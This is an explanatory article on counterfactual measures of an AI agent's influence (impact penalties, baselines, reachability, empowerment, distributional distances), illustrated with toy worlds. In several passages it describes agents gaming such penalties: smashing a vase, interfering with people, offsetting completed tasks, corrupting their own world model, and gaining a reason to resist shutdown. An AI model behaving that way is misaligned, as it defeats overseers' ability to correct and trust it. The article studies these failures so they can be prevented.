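# Counterfactual Definitions of an Agent's Influence on the World

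## What does it mean to measure an agent's influence?

An agent's influence on the world is the extent to which the future depends on that agent. An agent here is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a person, a robot, or a piece of software. Researchers usually quantify influence by measuring how much the actual world differs from a hypothetical one in which the agent is absent or does nothing. Definitions of this kind are called counterfactual because they depend on what would have happened otherwise.

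A measure of influence matters in AI safety because designers can describe a system's task far more easily than they can list the damage it might do along the way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. The robot will probably knock over a vase if one is in its path. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could still damage electrical sockets, walls and other things they did not think of. A penalty based on a general measure of influence might cover all of these at once.

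Defining an agent's influence as "the difference the agent makes" causes problems. A night watchman who holds the only keys to a building might spend an uneventful night at the desk. In the morning, every room is just as it would have been if the desk had been empty, so the watchman made no difference. But the watchman could have opened any door or flooded the basement. If the keys had fallen down a drain at midnight, the rooms would still have looked the same in the morning, but nobody could have got into them.

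### Difference made, control available, options changed

The difference made is how far the future under the agent's actual behaviour departs from the baseline, which is the world one compares it with. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a measure of this sort: they compared the world in which an AI is switched on with the world in which the switch-on signal never arrives. (Which baseline to use is a hard question in its own right.)

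An agent's control is the range of futures it could bring about, whether or not it does. The best-known measure of control is empowerment, which measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment* that this is only potential influence. In an example from *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025), a car with a full tank has more empowerment than the same car with an empty one, wherever the driver goes. Unused control can matter for safety. Amodei and colleagues would rather a cleaning robot did not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there.

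An agent's influence can be measured by the options it changes, meaning how much an action alters what the agent or somebody else can still reach or achieve afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, look for situations that the agent can no longer reach, or can reach less easily, than if it had done nothing. A related measure, attainable utility, tracks changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of goals. Researchers disagree about whose options should count. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that both measures take the agent's own perspective, and instead build a measure of what humans can attain.

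One of these quantities can be zero when another is not. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only give advice, to a person who follows it some fraction of the time. If a message recommends what the person was already going to do, their next action is the same with or without it, so the message's measured effect on that action is zero. But the message can still strengthen the person's habit of following advice, and as that habit grows, the outcomes they can secure whatever the AI says get worse.

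Control is also difficult to measure because two ranges of futures may have no clear ranking. Oberman compares a wealthy person who cannot leave the house with a poor person who can go anywhere. If one person can bring about every future the other can, and more, that person clearly has more control. Otherwise, someone has to choose an extra input, such as a weight for each kind of future, to produce a single score.

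### A room with a lamp and a vase

Researchers usually test such measures in small invented worlds. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna defended these worlds, saying that we know in advance what a sensible measure should do in them. She also admitted that their quirks can mislead researchers.

A simple example world is a room with a lamp, which is on or off, and a vase, which is intact or broken. This world has four possible states, where a state is a full description of the world at one moment. At each step, the agent does nothing (the "no-op"), toggles the lamp, or smashes the vase. At first, the lamp is off and the vase is intact. Nothing changes by itself, and nobody can mend the vase.

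| State now | After doing nothing | After toggling | After smashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, intact (start) | off, intact | on, intact | off, broken |
| on, intact | on, intact | off, intact | on, broken |
| off, broken | off, broken | on, broken | off, broken |
| on, broken | on, broken | off, broken | on, broken |

An agent that always does nothing makes no difference in this room, though it has plenty of control because it can reach three different next states at every step. Toggling the lamp makes a difference that another toggle undoes. Smashing the vase also makes a difference, and it permanently makes two of the four states unreachable.

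The table is a simple case of a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting over time. An action's result may be uncertain, so the model includes transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and the action. In the room example, these are all 0 or 1. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and it may involve chance. Together, the policy and the transition probabilities determine a probability distribution over possible futures. Most measures of the difference an agent makes compare two such distributions.

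An agent's goal is represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Below, the value of a state means the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state under the best policy. Suppose the reward is 1 for every step at which the lamp is on, starting with the present one, and γ is 0.9. If the lamp is on, the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the lamp is off, the agent needs one step to switch it on, so the value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The state of the vase affects neither value, so an agent with only this goal has no reason to avoid breaking it.

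The definition of empowerment uses two more ideas, entropy and mutual information, both from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome before one sees it. In bits, the entropy of X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, four equally likely states have 2, and a certain outcome has 0. Mutual information measures how much learning A reduces uncertainty about S: I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A), where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains once A is known.

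Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at the start to decide whether to toggle the lamp or do nothing. The lamp's next state has 1 bit of entropy before the action is known and none afterwards, so the action carries 1 bit of information about it. If the wire to the lamp is cut, the figure is 0, and if the switch works only half the time, it is about 0.31. Correlation alone would not be enough to show influence, because an agent that always reached for the switch as a timer turned the lamp on would seem to control it. Salge and colleagues therefore define the quantity by intervention, which means setting the action from outside and observing what follows.

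### When a measure is trivial

A measure of influence is trivial if it gives nearly every policy the same value, or if its value depends on how someone describes the world rather than on what the agent did.

A measure of influence can fail by giving every action the maximum score. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge for their approach. Everything an agent does or fails to do rearranges particles, and the disturbance compounds with time. If the description of the room includes the position of every air molecule, and an action scores 1 whenever the resulting state differs at all from the baseline, then toggling and smashing both score 1. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, expect the same in any chaotic environment, where small disturbances grow into large ones.

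A measure can also fail in the opposite way, by giving everything a score of zero. If the room is described only by its floor area, no action changes the description. Oberman gives a less obvious example, in which the task has only one state. A measure that compares next states gives zero there, even if the adviser has completely taken over the person's choices. To detect any influence, Oberman has to compare actions and next states together.

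Some scores also depend on how the world is described. If a measure counts the variables an action changes, toggling the light and smashing the vase both score 1 when each object is a single variable. If the vase is instead described as forty separate fragments of china, smashing it scores 40, and if the light is described by its brightness on a thousand patches of wall, toggling it scores 1,000, though the room is the same. Amodei and colleagues make this point with a spinning fan, which is a constant environment or a constantly changing one depending on the representation. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats a case in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that over a billion years the planets will drift from their present orbits. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human being is trivial by comparison. Empowerment also depends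 on an arbitrary choice of how many steps ahead to look, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that its value can jump with that choice.

A useful measure of influence probably can't rest on a neutral description of the world. Krakovna said on AXRP that a measure that ignores human values is unlikely to be useful. In her example, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, and whether this matters depends on whether anyone wanted that particular water. Some dependence on the description is therefore unavoidable, and it does no harm if people have chosen the description to reflect what they care about. The measure becomes trivial when the description was chosen by accident but still determines the score.

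### What a safety metric needs besides

A measure can avoid triviality and still be useless for safety, but researchers have not agreed on a list of further requirements. *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019) describes a long list by Alexander Turner, who developed attainable utility. Turner commented on the post that he had already stopped using the list as a guide. He preferred to start from the purpose of such a measure, which is that people should be able to correct an AI a few times and still get what they want. Several tests follow fairly directly from that purpose.

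The score should grow with the size of the change. Krakovna and colleagues fault an earlier measure, based on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, because it reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act. Breaking a hundred vases scores no higher than breaking one. Amodei and colleagues see a similar problem with empowerment. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for at most one bit, since the agent can only press it or not. But a larger change is not always more harmful. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that is penalized for the mass of its waste. It picks a reaction with little waste, most of it toxic, over one with more waste that is harmless.

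A measure of influence must also be practical to compute. The exact reachability measure needs a value for every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge is intractable in anything more complex than a gridworld, a toy world made of squares on a board. The lamp-and-vase room has four states and therefore 16 ordered pairs, but a room with 30 objects, each with two possible states, has about a billion states and a billion billion pairs.

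A score of zero on a measure of influence should have a definite meaning. Oberman requires the adviser's power to be exactly zero when its messages have no causal effect. Heitzig and Potham require a person's capability for a goal to be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching it. For Salge and colleagues, zero empowerment means that the agent has no influence on anything it can perceive. An idle but powerful machine scores zero on the difference it makes but far above zero on control, so how reassuring a zero is depends on which quantity was measured.

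Finally, an agent should not be able to lower its score by behaving badly. Suppose designers penalise the agent in the room for control, measured by the number of states it can reach next. That number is three with the vase intact and two with it broken, so an agent with nothing else to do will smash the vase at once. Amodei and colleagues foresaw this incentive, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for AI agents, repeats the warning. Other penalties reward interference, in which the agent stops a change that would have happened without it, or offsetting, in which it undoes a wanted result after collecting the reward.

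### A number to report and a penalty to train on

That last test matters only when something optimises against the measure. An impact penalty makes the agent do this by design. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β times its measured influence, where β is the penalty's weight. Training favours whatever raises this total, including methods that no designer anticipated. For example, Naiff and Goel point out that if the agent estimates its impact with its own model of the world, it has an incentive to corrupt that model.

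A number that overseers only read creates no such pressure, at least at first. The count of open next states is a terrible penalty but works as a report, because it would rise when the cleaning robot picked up the bucket, and a person could then go and look. A report needs a meaningful zero and a sense of scale, and it must be practical to compute regularly. A trivial measure fails as a report as well as a penalty, since overseers learn nothing from a value that is always at its maximum.

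A penalty on influence also has to let the agent do useful work. Barnett quotes Rohin Shah's doubt that any measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still let the AI do something worthwhile. Much then depends on β, the weight of the penalty, which isn't needed if influence is only being reported. The obvious method is to start with a β so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might lower β a million times while the agent still does nothing, then skip the safe range with the next step and make the agent dangerous.

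Lindner and colleagues suggest an intermediate use, in which a high score prompts the system to ask its designer for feedback instead of penalizing it. This puts less pressure on the score than a penalty would, but training still pushes the score down if the questions slow the agent or if developers keep only the versions that seldom trigger them.

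## What is the world without the agent?

Every counterfactual measure compares the actual world with a baseline, the world without the agent. Once the agent is running, nobody can observe that baseline, so whoever models it has to decide what "without the agent" means. It could mean that the agent never started, that it did nothing from the beginning, or that it skipped only its latest action. The choice changes the score, and a bad choice can reward an agent for behaving worse than it would have with no penalty on its influence.

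### A signal that might fail

Armstrong and Levinstein define the world without the agent as one in which the AI never starts. The AI starts only if it receives a signal sent through a wire, and something noisy along the way, such as an unstable gas, has a tiny chance of blocking that signal. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The baseline is the probability distribution over worlds given ¬X, assuming that the operators don't try again. An AI has low impact if the worlds given X look much like the worlds given ¬X.

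The gas is needed because the conditional probability P(A | ¬X), which equals P(A and ¬X) divided by P(¬X), is undefined if the AI is certain to start. Any chance of failure above zero is enough, so the designers can make failure so rare that the AI will almost certainly run.

Conditioning on ¬X differs from imagining the world without the AI. Conditioning means learning that the signal failed and updating on everything this suggests, including what caused the failure. A causal supposition blocks the signal but leaves everything that came before it unchanged. Suppose that one night in a hundred is stormy, that the signal fails on half of the stormy nights and on one calm night in a thousand, and that a storm always blows the vase over. Given that the signal failed, the chance of a storm is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83%, so the vase is probably broken in the conditional baseline.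 An AI that left the vase alone would seem to have made a large difference, and could reduce that difference by smashing it. Under the causal supposition, the chance of a storm stays at 1%.

Armstrong and Levinstein grant that a causal supposition may be better for anyone interested in what the AI brings about, but they use conditioning for simplicity. The gas in their setup makes this choice fairly harmless. If the noise in the gas is unrelated to the weather and anything else that matters, a failed signal is not evidence about those things, so the two kinds of supposition agree.

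A world in which the AI never started lacks both the AI's actions and its presence. A robot standing motionless in a doorway is doing nothing, but people still have to walk around it. Armstrong and Levinstein would seal the AI in a box so that nobody outside can tell whether it is on, so only its decisions can make a difference. Lindner and colleagues point out that later work replaced "never deployed" with "deployed but doing nothing", and that the two can differ because an AI that does nothing can still affect the world by being there. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) keeps them separate, with a model that has the usual transition probabilities for each action and another set for a world with no agent.

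### Three baselines for an agent that acts in steps

In a Markov decision process, choosing a baseline means choosing which state to compare with the actual state at step t.

- The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state that the world would have reached by step t if the agent had chosen the no-op every time.
- The stepwise inaction baseline follows the agent's real behaviour up to step t − 1 and replaces only the last action with a no-op.

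The lamp-and-vase room is enough to distinguish them, even with a crude deviation measure that adds 1 for each step where the actual state differs from the baseline state. Each row below covers ten steps. In the last two rows, a person walks in and switches the lamp on during the third step.

| What happens | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent switches the lamp on at step 1 and leaves it on | 10 | 10 | 1 |
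| Agent switches it on at step 1 and off at step 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Person switches it on, agent does nothing | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Person switches it on, agent switches it off at step 4 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent can reduce its penalty from 8 to 1 by undoing what the person did, which is called interference. With the inaction baseline, it can reduce its penalty from 10 to 1 by undoing what it did itself. This is called offsetting, and it is a nuisance if somebody had asked for the lamp to be on. Stepwise inaction rewards neither, because the agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change. But it also penalizes the agent for tidying up after itself.

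### Sushi and a vase on a belt

Krakovna and colleagues built a small world for each of the two problems. In the sushi world, a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can take a route that leaves the dish alone or an equally short one that pushes the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the dish, nobody can restore the starting state, so a penalty for departing from that state gives the agent a reason to push the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

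Interference can harm people even when no single act looks serious, because people are usually in the middle of improving things. Marklund and colleagues give an example on a 48-by-48 board, where human activity tends to move the state towards a square that people like. If the state stayed where it was when the agent arrived, its total discounted value to people would be about 4.1. If there were no agent and people carried on, the total would be about 7.8. An agent that held everything in place would therefore deprive people of nearly half the value they would have had without it. Naiff and Goel drop the starting-state baseline for much the same reason.

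In another example, a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline, the vase breaks because the agent does nothing. After the agent rescues the vase and collects the points, it therefore incurs a penalty at every step while the vase stays intact. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

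The stepwise baseline removes that incentive but misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. The vase is still whole when the comparison takes place. By the time it breaks, skipping the agent's latest action would not have saved it, so the vase is broken in the baseline too. The usual fix is to run two simulations, called inaction rollouts, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, in which the agent does nothing from then on. An earlier version of the method compared the two at a single later step and missed anything that happened afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps, giving the step k ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. If the measure counts broken vases, γ is 0.9 and the vase will break two steps after the comparison, the penalty is 0.9² = 0.81, compared with 0 without rollouts.

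They then tested each baseline with several deviation measures. The agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state and updates it after every step. It trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring randomly less and less over the first 9,000. A performance score, hidden from the agent, measured how well its behaviour matched what the designers wanted, scaled so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant interference or offsetting. The results are averages over 20 random seeds.

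The deviation measures were unreachability (how hard it is to get back to the baseline state), relative reachability (the average loss of access to all states) and attainable utility. Discounted versions account for the number of steps needed to reach a state, while undiscounted versions account only for whether it can be reached. Some versions count only losses, and others also count gains. Failures occurred in only two of the six combinations of world and baseline.

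| Deviation measure | Sushi world, starting-state baseline | Vase world, inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | avoids interference | offsets |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | avoids interference | avoids offsetting |
| Relative reachability, discounted | interferes | offsets |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | interferes | avoids offsetting |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses and gains | interferes | offsets |
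| Attainable utility, losses only | interferes | offsets some of the time |
| Attainable utility, losses and gains | interferes | offsets |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so the combinations that scored 0 did worse than using no penalty at all. The researchers tried eight values of the penalty weight β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept whichever gave the best hidden score. A badly chosen weight is therefore unlikely to explain the failures. The successes somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because a real designer would not have the hidden score to tune against. The agent also had a perfect model of what each no-op would lead to, which would be hard to get outside a toy world.

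Some of the passes are less impressive than they look. Unreachability avoids interference in the sushi world only because the starting state is out of reach whatever the agent does, so the penalty stays at its maximum of 1 and cannot influence any choice. The undiscounted measures that count only losses avoid offsetting because taking a vase off a belt is reversible. They assign no penalty to that or any other reversible change, so the agent has nothing to offset.

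All the measures did well in both worlds with the stepwise baseline, which became the usual choice. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu et al., 2025) still uses it, on the grounds that it penalizes each action only once and does not penalize inaction.

### When undoing is the right thing to do

Both worlds test for bad offsetting, and neither contains a case where the agent ought to undo something. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) argued that such cases are common and that the stepwise baseline gets them wrong even with rollouts.

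Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop. The default is now that the door stays open, so the agent has no reason to close it on the way out. In a fuller version, which Lindner and colleagues take from another 2020 paper that Krakovna co-wrote, wind can blow through the open door and knock over a vase. The rollout includes the broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty for it when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door and saves the vase.

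In the other, worse example, a car has to drive along a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian crossing. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed unless the agent intervenes. The rollout predicts the collision as soon as the car accelerates, so the agent is penalized then. When the car reaches the light, doing nothing means driving through, so running over the pedestrian adds no further penalty, while braking would probably add one. With the inaction baseline, the car never set off and the pedestrian is unharmed, which gives the agent a reason to brake.

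So there is a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. Stepwise inaction discourages offsetting by treating each past action as part of the baseline, but for the same reason it doesn't reward an agent for preventing the consequences of those actions. Whether undoing an action is good depends on whether the action was the point of the task (rescuing the vase) or only a means to it (opening the door), and no baseline contains that information.

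Vika suggests using the reward to discourage the agent from undoing its task. The designer returns to the inaction baseline, which permits all offsetting, and rewards the agent in every state where the task stays done, rather than once when it succeeds. An agent that earns a point for each step with an intact vase does worse by putting the vase back on the belt, provided the points outweigh the penalty. This seems fair to ask of a designer, who has to specify what the agent should do anyway and needs the penalty only for what it should not do.

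If the designer can't write such a reward, and the existing one arrives only when the agent achieves something, the baseline could restart from the current state each time the agent receives a reward. From then on, the baseline would include the rescued vase. Rollouts are still necessary at each restart and at the end of the episode. Another problem is that the inaction baseline depends on how many steps have passed, whereas standard learning methods assume that the current state contains everything relevant. One could avoid this by computing a single penalty at the start that compares the agent's whole plan with a plan of doing nothing.

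Lindner and colleagues doubt that rewarding completed states will work in general. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm that comes with those states. Many tasks have no completed state to reward, because the agent collects points as it goes. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task also has a new reason to resist being switched off. This last objection seems the most serious to designers of impact measures, because impact penalties are supposed to make an AI easier to correct.

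Naiff and Goel describe a compromise in which the agent commits to a policy for a limited number of steps, and the result is compared with doing nothing over the same window. A robot that opens a door to fetch groceries has an incentive to close it before the window ends. It has no incentive to reverse what it did last year, and such a reversal could do damage because people have since made plans around the change. However, the penalty misses effects that arrive after the window ends.

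### When doing nothing is the dangerous choice

All of this assumes that the no-op is a sensible stand-in for the agent's absence. It usually is for a cleaning robot, but when a no-op would be catastrophic, the stepwise baseline leaves nearly any damage unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road, where a no-op at any moment would result in a crash. The agent can spill coffee all over the car without penalty, because the coffee would also have ended up on the floor in the crash.

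Starting the comparison earlier helps if the car was parked at the time but, as Lindner and colleagues note, not if the AI took over from a human driver on a motorway, because the car was already moving. They consider finding a safe baseline for continuous control an open problem that researchers must solve before impact penalties are usable there. An expert could write a safe default policy by hand, such as following the road, but that takes time and isn't always feasible, and a default written for a car wouldn't work for a surgical robot.

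A commenter on Vika's post asked whether the baseline should carry some judgement about what ought to happen. Vika replied that the baseline is only meant to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause, and that specifying what ought to happen usually takes human input for each new environment. The reply is consistent, but Tong and colleagues' experiments show a drawback. In their world, some vats have a person trapped inside, and the agent can free the person only by smashing the vat. In one layout, an agent trained only to reach its goal freed the person 98.7% of the time, because the vat was in the way. After the researchers added a stepwise penalty for side effects, the rate fell to 0.3%, because the penalty counts leaving someone in a vat, the default outcome, as no impact. The rate rose to 99.8% once they added a separate reward for benefits to others.

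Several researchers have replaced the no-op with a more competent substitute. Turner suggested in the same comment thread training a "dumber" policy and using it as the default at each step. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm relative to any reference policy that the designer chooses. Marklund and colleagues mention a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy in which the baseline agent hands every decision to a human. But the freedom to choose a reference makes the resulting number harder to interpret. Marklund and colleagues object to a similar definition because an agent can fall short of a very good reference policy without doing any damage.

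Another candidate is the world as it would be if the agent acted at random. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) approximates having no recommender with one that picks items at random, and treats the changes in users' tastes under it as natural. This is reasonable for a feed that has to show something. In other settings, whether the baseline is reasonable depends on how easily random actions can do damage. Marklund and colleagues expect an agent pressing random keys in the building game Minecraft to change almost nothing, but in some environments random actions could be ruinous.

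### A person without the assistant

For an AI that helps someone with a task, a more natural baseline is the same person doing the task alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies this baseline to systems that narrow an expert's options to a shortlist. Such a system does harm when an expert who would have been right unaided gets the answer wrong with the shortlist. The same expert can't see the same case for the first time both with and without the shortlist, so estimates of this harm rely on an assumption about how experts' answers respond to different shortlists. Predictions from two studies with human subjects showed a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm, since a system can raise average accuracy while leading some experts into mistakes they would not have made alone. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes a broader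 comparison of users with and without an agent's support, including whether they keep the ability to do things without it.

That ability may change over time. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which skill loss grows from almost nothing just after training to about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without use. Cognitive skills decay roughly twice as fast as physical ones. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) proves that more AI assistance lowers the long-run distribution of human skill, but only in a model where assistance replaces effort one for one and effort maintains skill. The proof does not establish how often those assumptions hold.

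Direct evidence about AI is more limited. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study of experienced doctors performing colonoscopies without AI. They found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The paper treats this as early, contested evidence. The study included only nineteen doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of performance didn't fall significantly.

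If the decline is real, "the person without the assistant" describes two different people, today's doctor with the AI switched off and the doctor who never had it. Suppose that doctors using the AI find adenomas in 30% of procedures. The AI then adds 7.6 percentage points compared with the first doctor and 1.6 compared with the second. Under the first comparison, its apparent benefit grows as doctors get worse at working without it. Switching the AI off for a day gives the stepwise baseline, which treats the harm already done as part of the default.

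Recording people's unaided performance before they get the tool provides a starting-state baseline, but this doesn't fully solve the problem because people also improve with practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available, then alone again. Those who never asked for help got substantially better between the first and last rounds. In the last round they solved 3.86 puzzles a minute, against 3.42 for those who had asked. But participants chose whether to ask, so some of that gap may have been there from the start. To estimate the assistant's effect, researchers would have to assign it at random and withhold it from the other participants long enough for skills to diverge.

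## How far apart are the two futures?

Once a baseline is chosen, measuring an agent's influence is an ordinary statistical problem of estimating the size of a causal effect. Medical researchers face the same problem when they ask how much a drug changes patients' outcomes compared with no drug. Here the agent's action corresponds to giving the drug, and the no-op corresponds to withholding it.

### The average causal effect

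The simplest effect size covers a single variable. Write do(a) for setting the agent's action to a from outside, and E for an average over chance. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, give the standard definition of the average causal effect on a variable Y, which for an agent with a no-op is:

E[Y | do(a)] − E[Y | do(no-op)]

Let Y be 1 if the vase in the room is broken and 0 if it is intact. Smashing the vase has an effect of 1 and toggling the lamp has an effect of 0. Now suppose the vase is tottering on a shelf and has a 0.3 chance of falling at the next step anyway. Smashing raises the chance of a broken vase from 0.3 to 1, so its effect is 0.7.

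The drawback is that somebody has to choose Y, whereas a general measure was meant to cover the things that nobody thought of.

The average outcome can also stay the same while the distribution of outcomes changes a lot. *Semiparametric counterfactual density estimation* (2021) plots six differently shaped distributions that all have a mean of zero and a variance of four. *Distributional Discontinuity Design* (2026) describes two treatments with an average effect of zero, one that doubles the standard deviation of the outcome and another that harms half the population and benefits the other half. An AI that manages someone's savings could also leave the average unchanged by swapping a safe sum for an even chance of doubling it or losing it all.

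### Distances between whole distributions

The obvious remedy is to compare everything that might happen under the action with everything that might happen under the baseline. Kim, Kim and Kennedy (2018), in *Causal effects based on distributional distances*, define a causal effect as the L₁ distance between the two outcome distributions, which adds up the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. Half of that sum is the total variation distance:

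TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|

The total variation distance between the distributions P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no outcome is possible under both.

In the original room, toggling the lamp leads to "on, intact" and doing nothing leads to "off, intact". These outcomes never overlap, so toggling scores 1. Smashing the vase also scores 1, for the same reason. When the vase is tottering, smashing it scores 0.7, but toggling the lamp still scores 1 because the lamp never comes on by itself, so total variation now gives the harmless action a higher score than the harmful one.

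Oberman accepts that total variation is blunt in this way but uses it because it limits the damage to anything people might value. If a reward lies between 0 and 1, its expected value at the next step can't differ between the two worlds by more than the total variation distance. The limit is looser over many steps. If the two worlds start in the same state and their one-step distributions never differ by more than κ, total discounted reward can differ by at most κ/(1 − γ)². With κ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, that is 5 out of a possible 10, so an agent that redirects only 5% of the probability at each step might deprive people of half the maximum reward. A very small total variation distance is therefore reassuring whatever people care about, though a large one might only mean that a lamp is on.

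The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how surprising the actual outcomes would be to somebody who expected the baseline. In bits, it is:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(s) log₂ [P(s) / Q(s)]

Smashing the tottering vase scores log₂(1/0.3), or about 1.7 bits. Toggling the lamp scores infinity, because the baseline gives a lit lamp zero probability. If a loose connection turned the lamp on one time in a thousand, toggling it would score about 10 bits, still nearly six times as much as smashing the vase. The divergence is larger when the outcome is rarer under the baseline, but a rare outcome needn't be important. The order of the two distributions also matters. Swapping them makes the vase's score infinite too, because an intact vase is impossible after the smash.

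Transport distance, also called Wasserstein distance, is the only one of these measures that depends on how different two outcomes are. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread over the possible states, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by how far it moves. If we set the distance for a change in the lamp at 1 and for a broken vase at 100, toggling the lamp scores 1. Smashing the tottering vase scores 70, because 0.7 of the sand has to move a distance of 100.

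This finally ranks the vase above the lamp, but only because a person supplied the 1 and the 100. *Distributional Discontinuity Design* uses a version that squares the distances. Its outcomes are numbers, so the distances between them are already defined. States of the world have no ready-made distance, so Oberman treats transport distance as a possible refinement and leaves it out. All of these scores also depend on how detailed the description of the state is, since nearly every action scores 1 once the description includes air molecules.

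### When the choice matters but the odds stay the same

Suppose the lamp has two switches and lights only when they are in different positions, a relation logicians call "exclusive or". The agent sets one switch, and a fair coin sets the other.

The lamp lights when exactly one of the two switches is up. The agent sets one switch and a fair coin sets the other, so the lamp lights half the time whichever choice the agent makes. The agent's average causal effect on the lamp is therefore 0, and so is every distance between the lamp's distributions under the two choices. Yet however the coin landed, the opposite choice would have changed whether the lamp lit.

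The two verdicts come from different counterfactuals. A distributional counterfactual compares the odds with and without the action. An individual counterfactual changes only the action on one particular occasion and keeps everything else fixed, including how the coin landed. Imagine a disease that kills half of its patients, and a drug that saves everyone who would have died and kills everyone who would have lived. The death rate is 50% with or without the drug, even though the drug changes the outcome for every patient.

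A randomized trial can't distinguish that drug from a sugar pill, because it compares the distributions of outcomes in the treated and untreated groups and never observes the same patient both ways. To detect the drug's effect, researchers would have to find out what separates the two kinds of patient and record it. For the lamp, that means recording the other switch. Once the description of the outcome includes both the lamp and the other switch, the total variation distance between the agent's two choices rises from 0 to 1, because each choice produces combinations that are impossible under the other.

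Which counterfactual to use depends on the purpose. For limiting risk in advance, the distributional one seems right, since nobody's prospects get worse if the odds stay the same. Somebody deciding afterwards who is to blame for a death will care about the individual one. But a distributional score of zero can change when the agent gains information. If it gets a sensor that shows the other switch's position, it can match that switch every time and keep the lamp off for good. The agent then controls the lamp completely, even though the wiring and the available actions are the same as before.

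### Cutting the wire

Janzing and colleagues reject the average causal effect because of cases like this one. They wanted to measure the strength of each arrow in a causal diagram, where an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. Anyone who draws such a diagram has to decide which weak links to leave out, so an arrow of zero strength ought to be safe to delete. They propose five postulates, without claiming that every reasonable measure must satisfy them:

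- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the diagram without those arrows is still consistent with the joint distribution of all the variables.
- If the whole diagram is X → Y, the strength of the arrow is the mutual information between X and Y.
- The strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes.
- The strength of X → Y is at least the mutual information that X and Y still share once Y's other direct causes are known.
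- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

Their definition treats the arrow from X to Y as a wire that carries the value of X. They imagine cutting the wire and feeding the loose end random values that have the same distribution as X but are independent of everything else. The strength of the arrow is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P ‖ P_cut), where P is the actual joint distribution and P_cut is the distribution after the cut. In their example, X is whether a patient chooses to get vaccinated and Y is whether the patient gets infected. Older patients want the vaccine more but benefit from it less. Cutting the arrow means handing out the same number of doses at random.

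Suppose the agent sets its switch by tossing a coin of its own. The two switches together determine whether the lamp is on. After the cut, the lamp is on half the time however the switches are set, so the strength of the arrow is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. This measure detects the influence that the comparison of odds missed.

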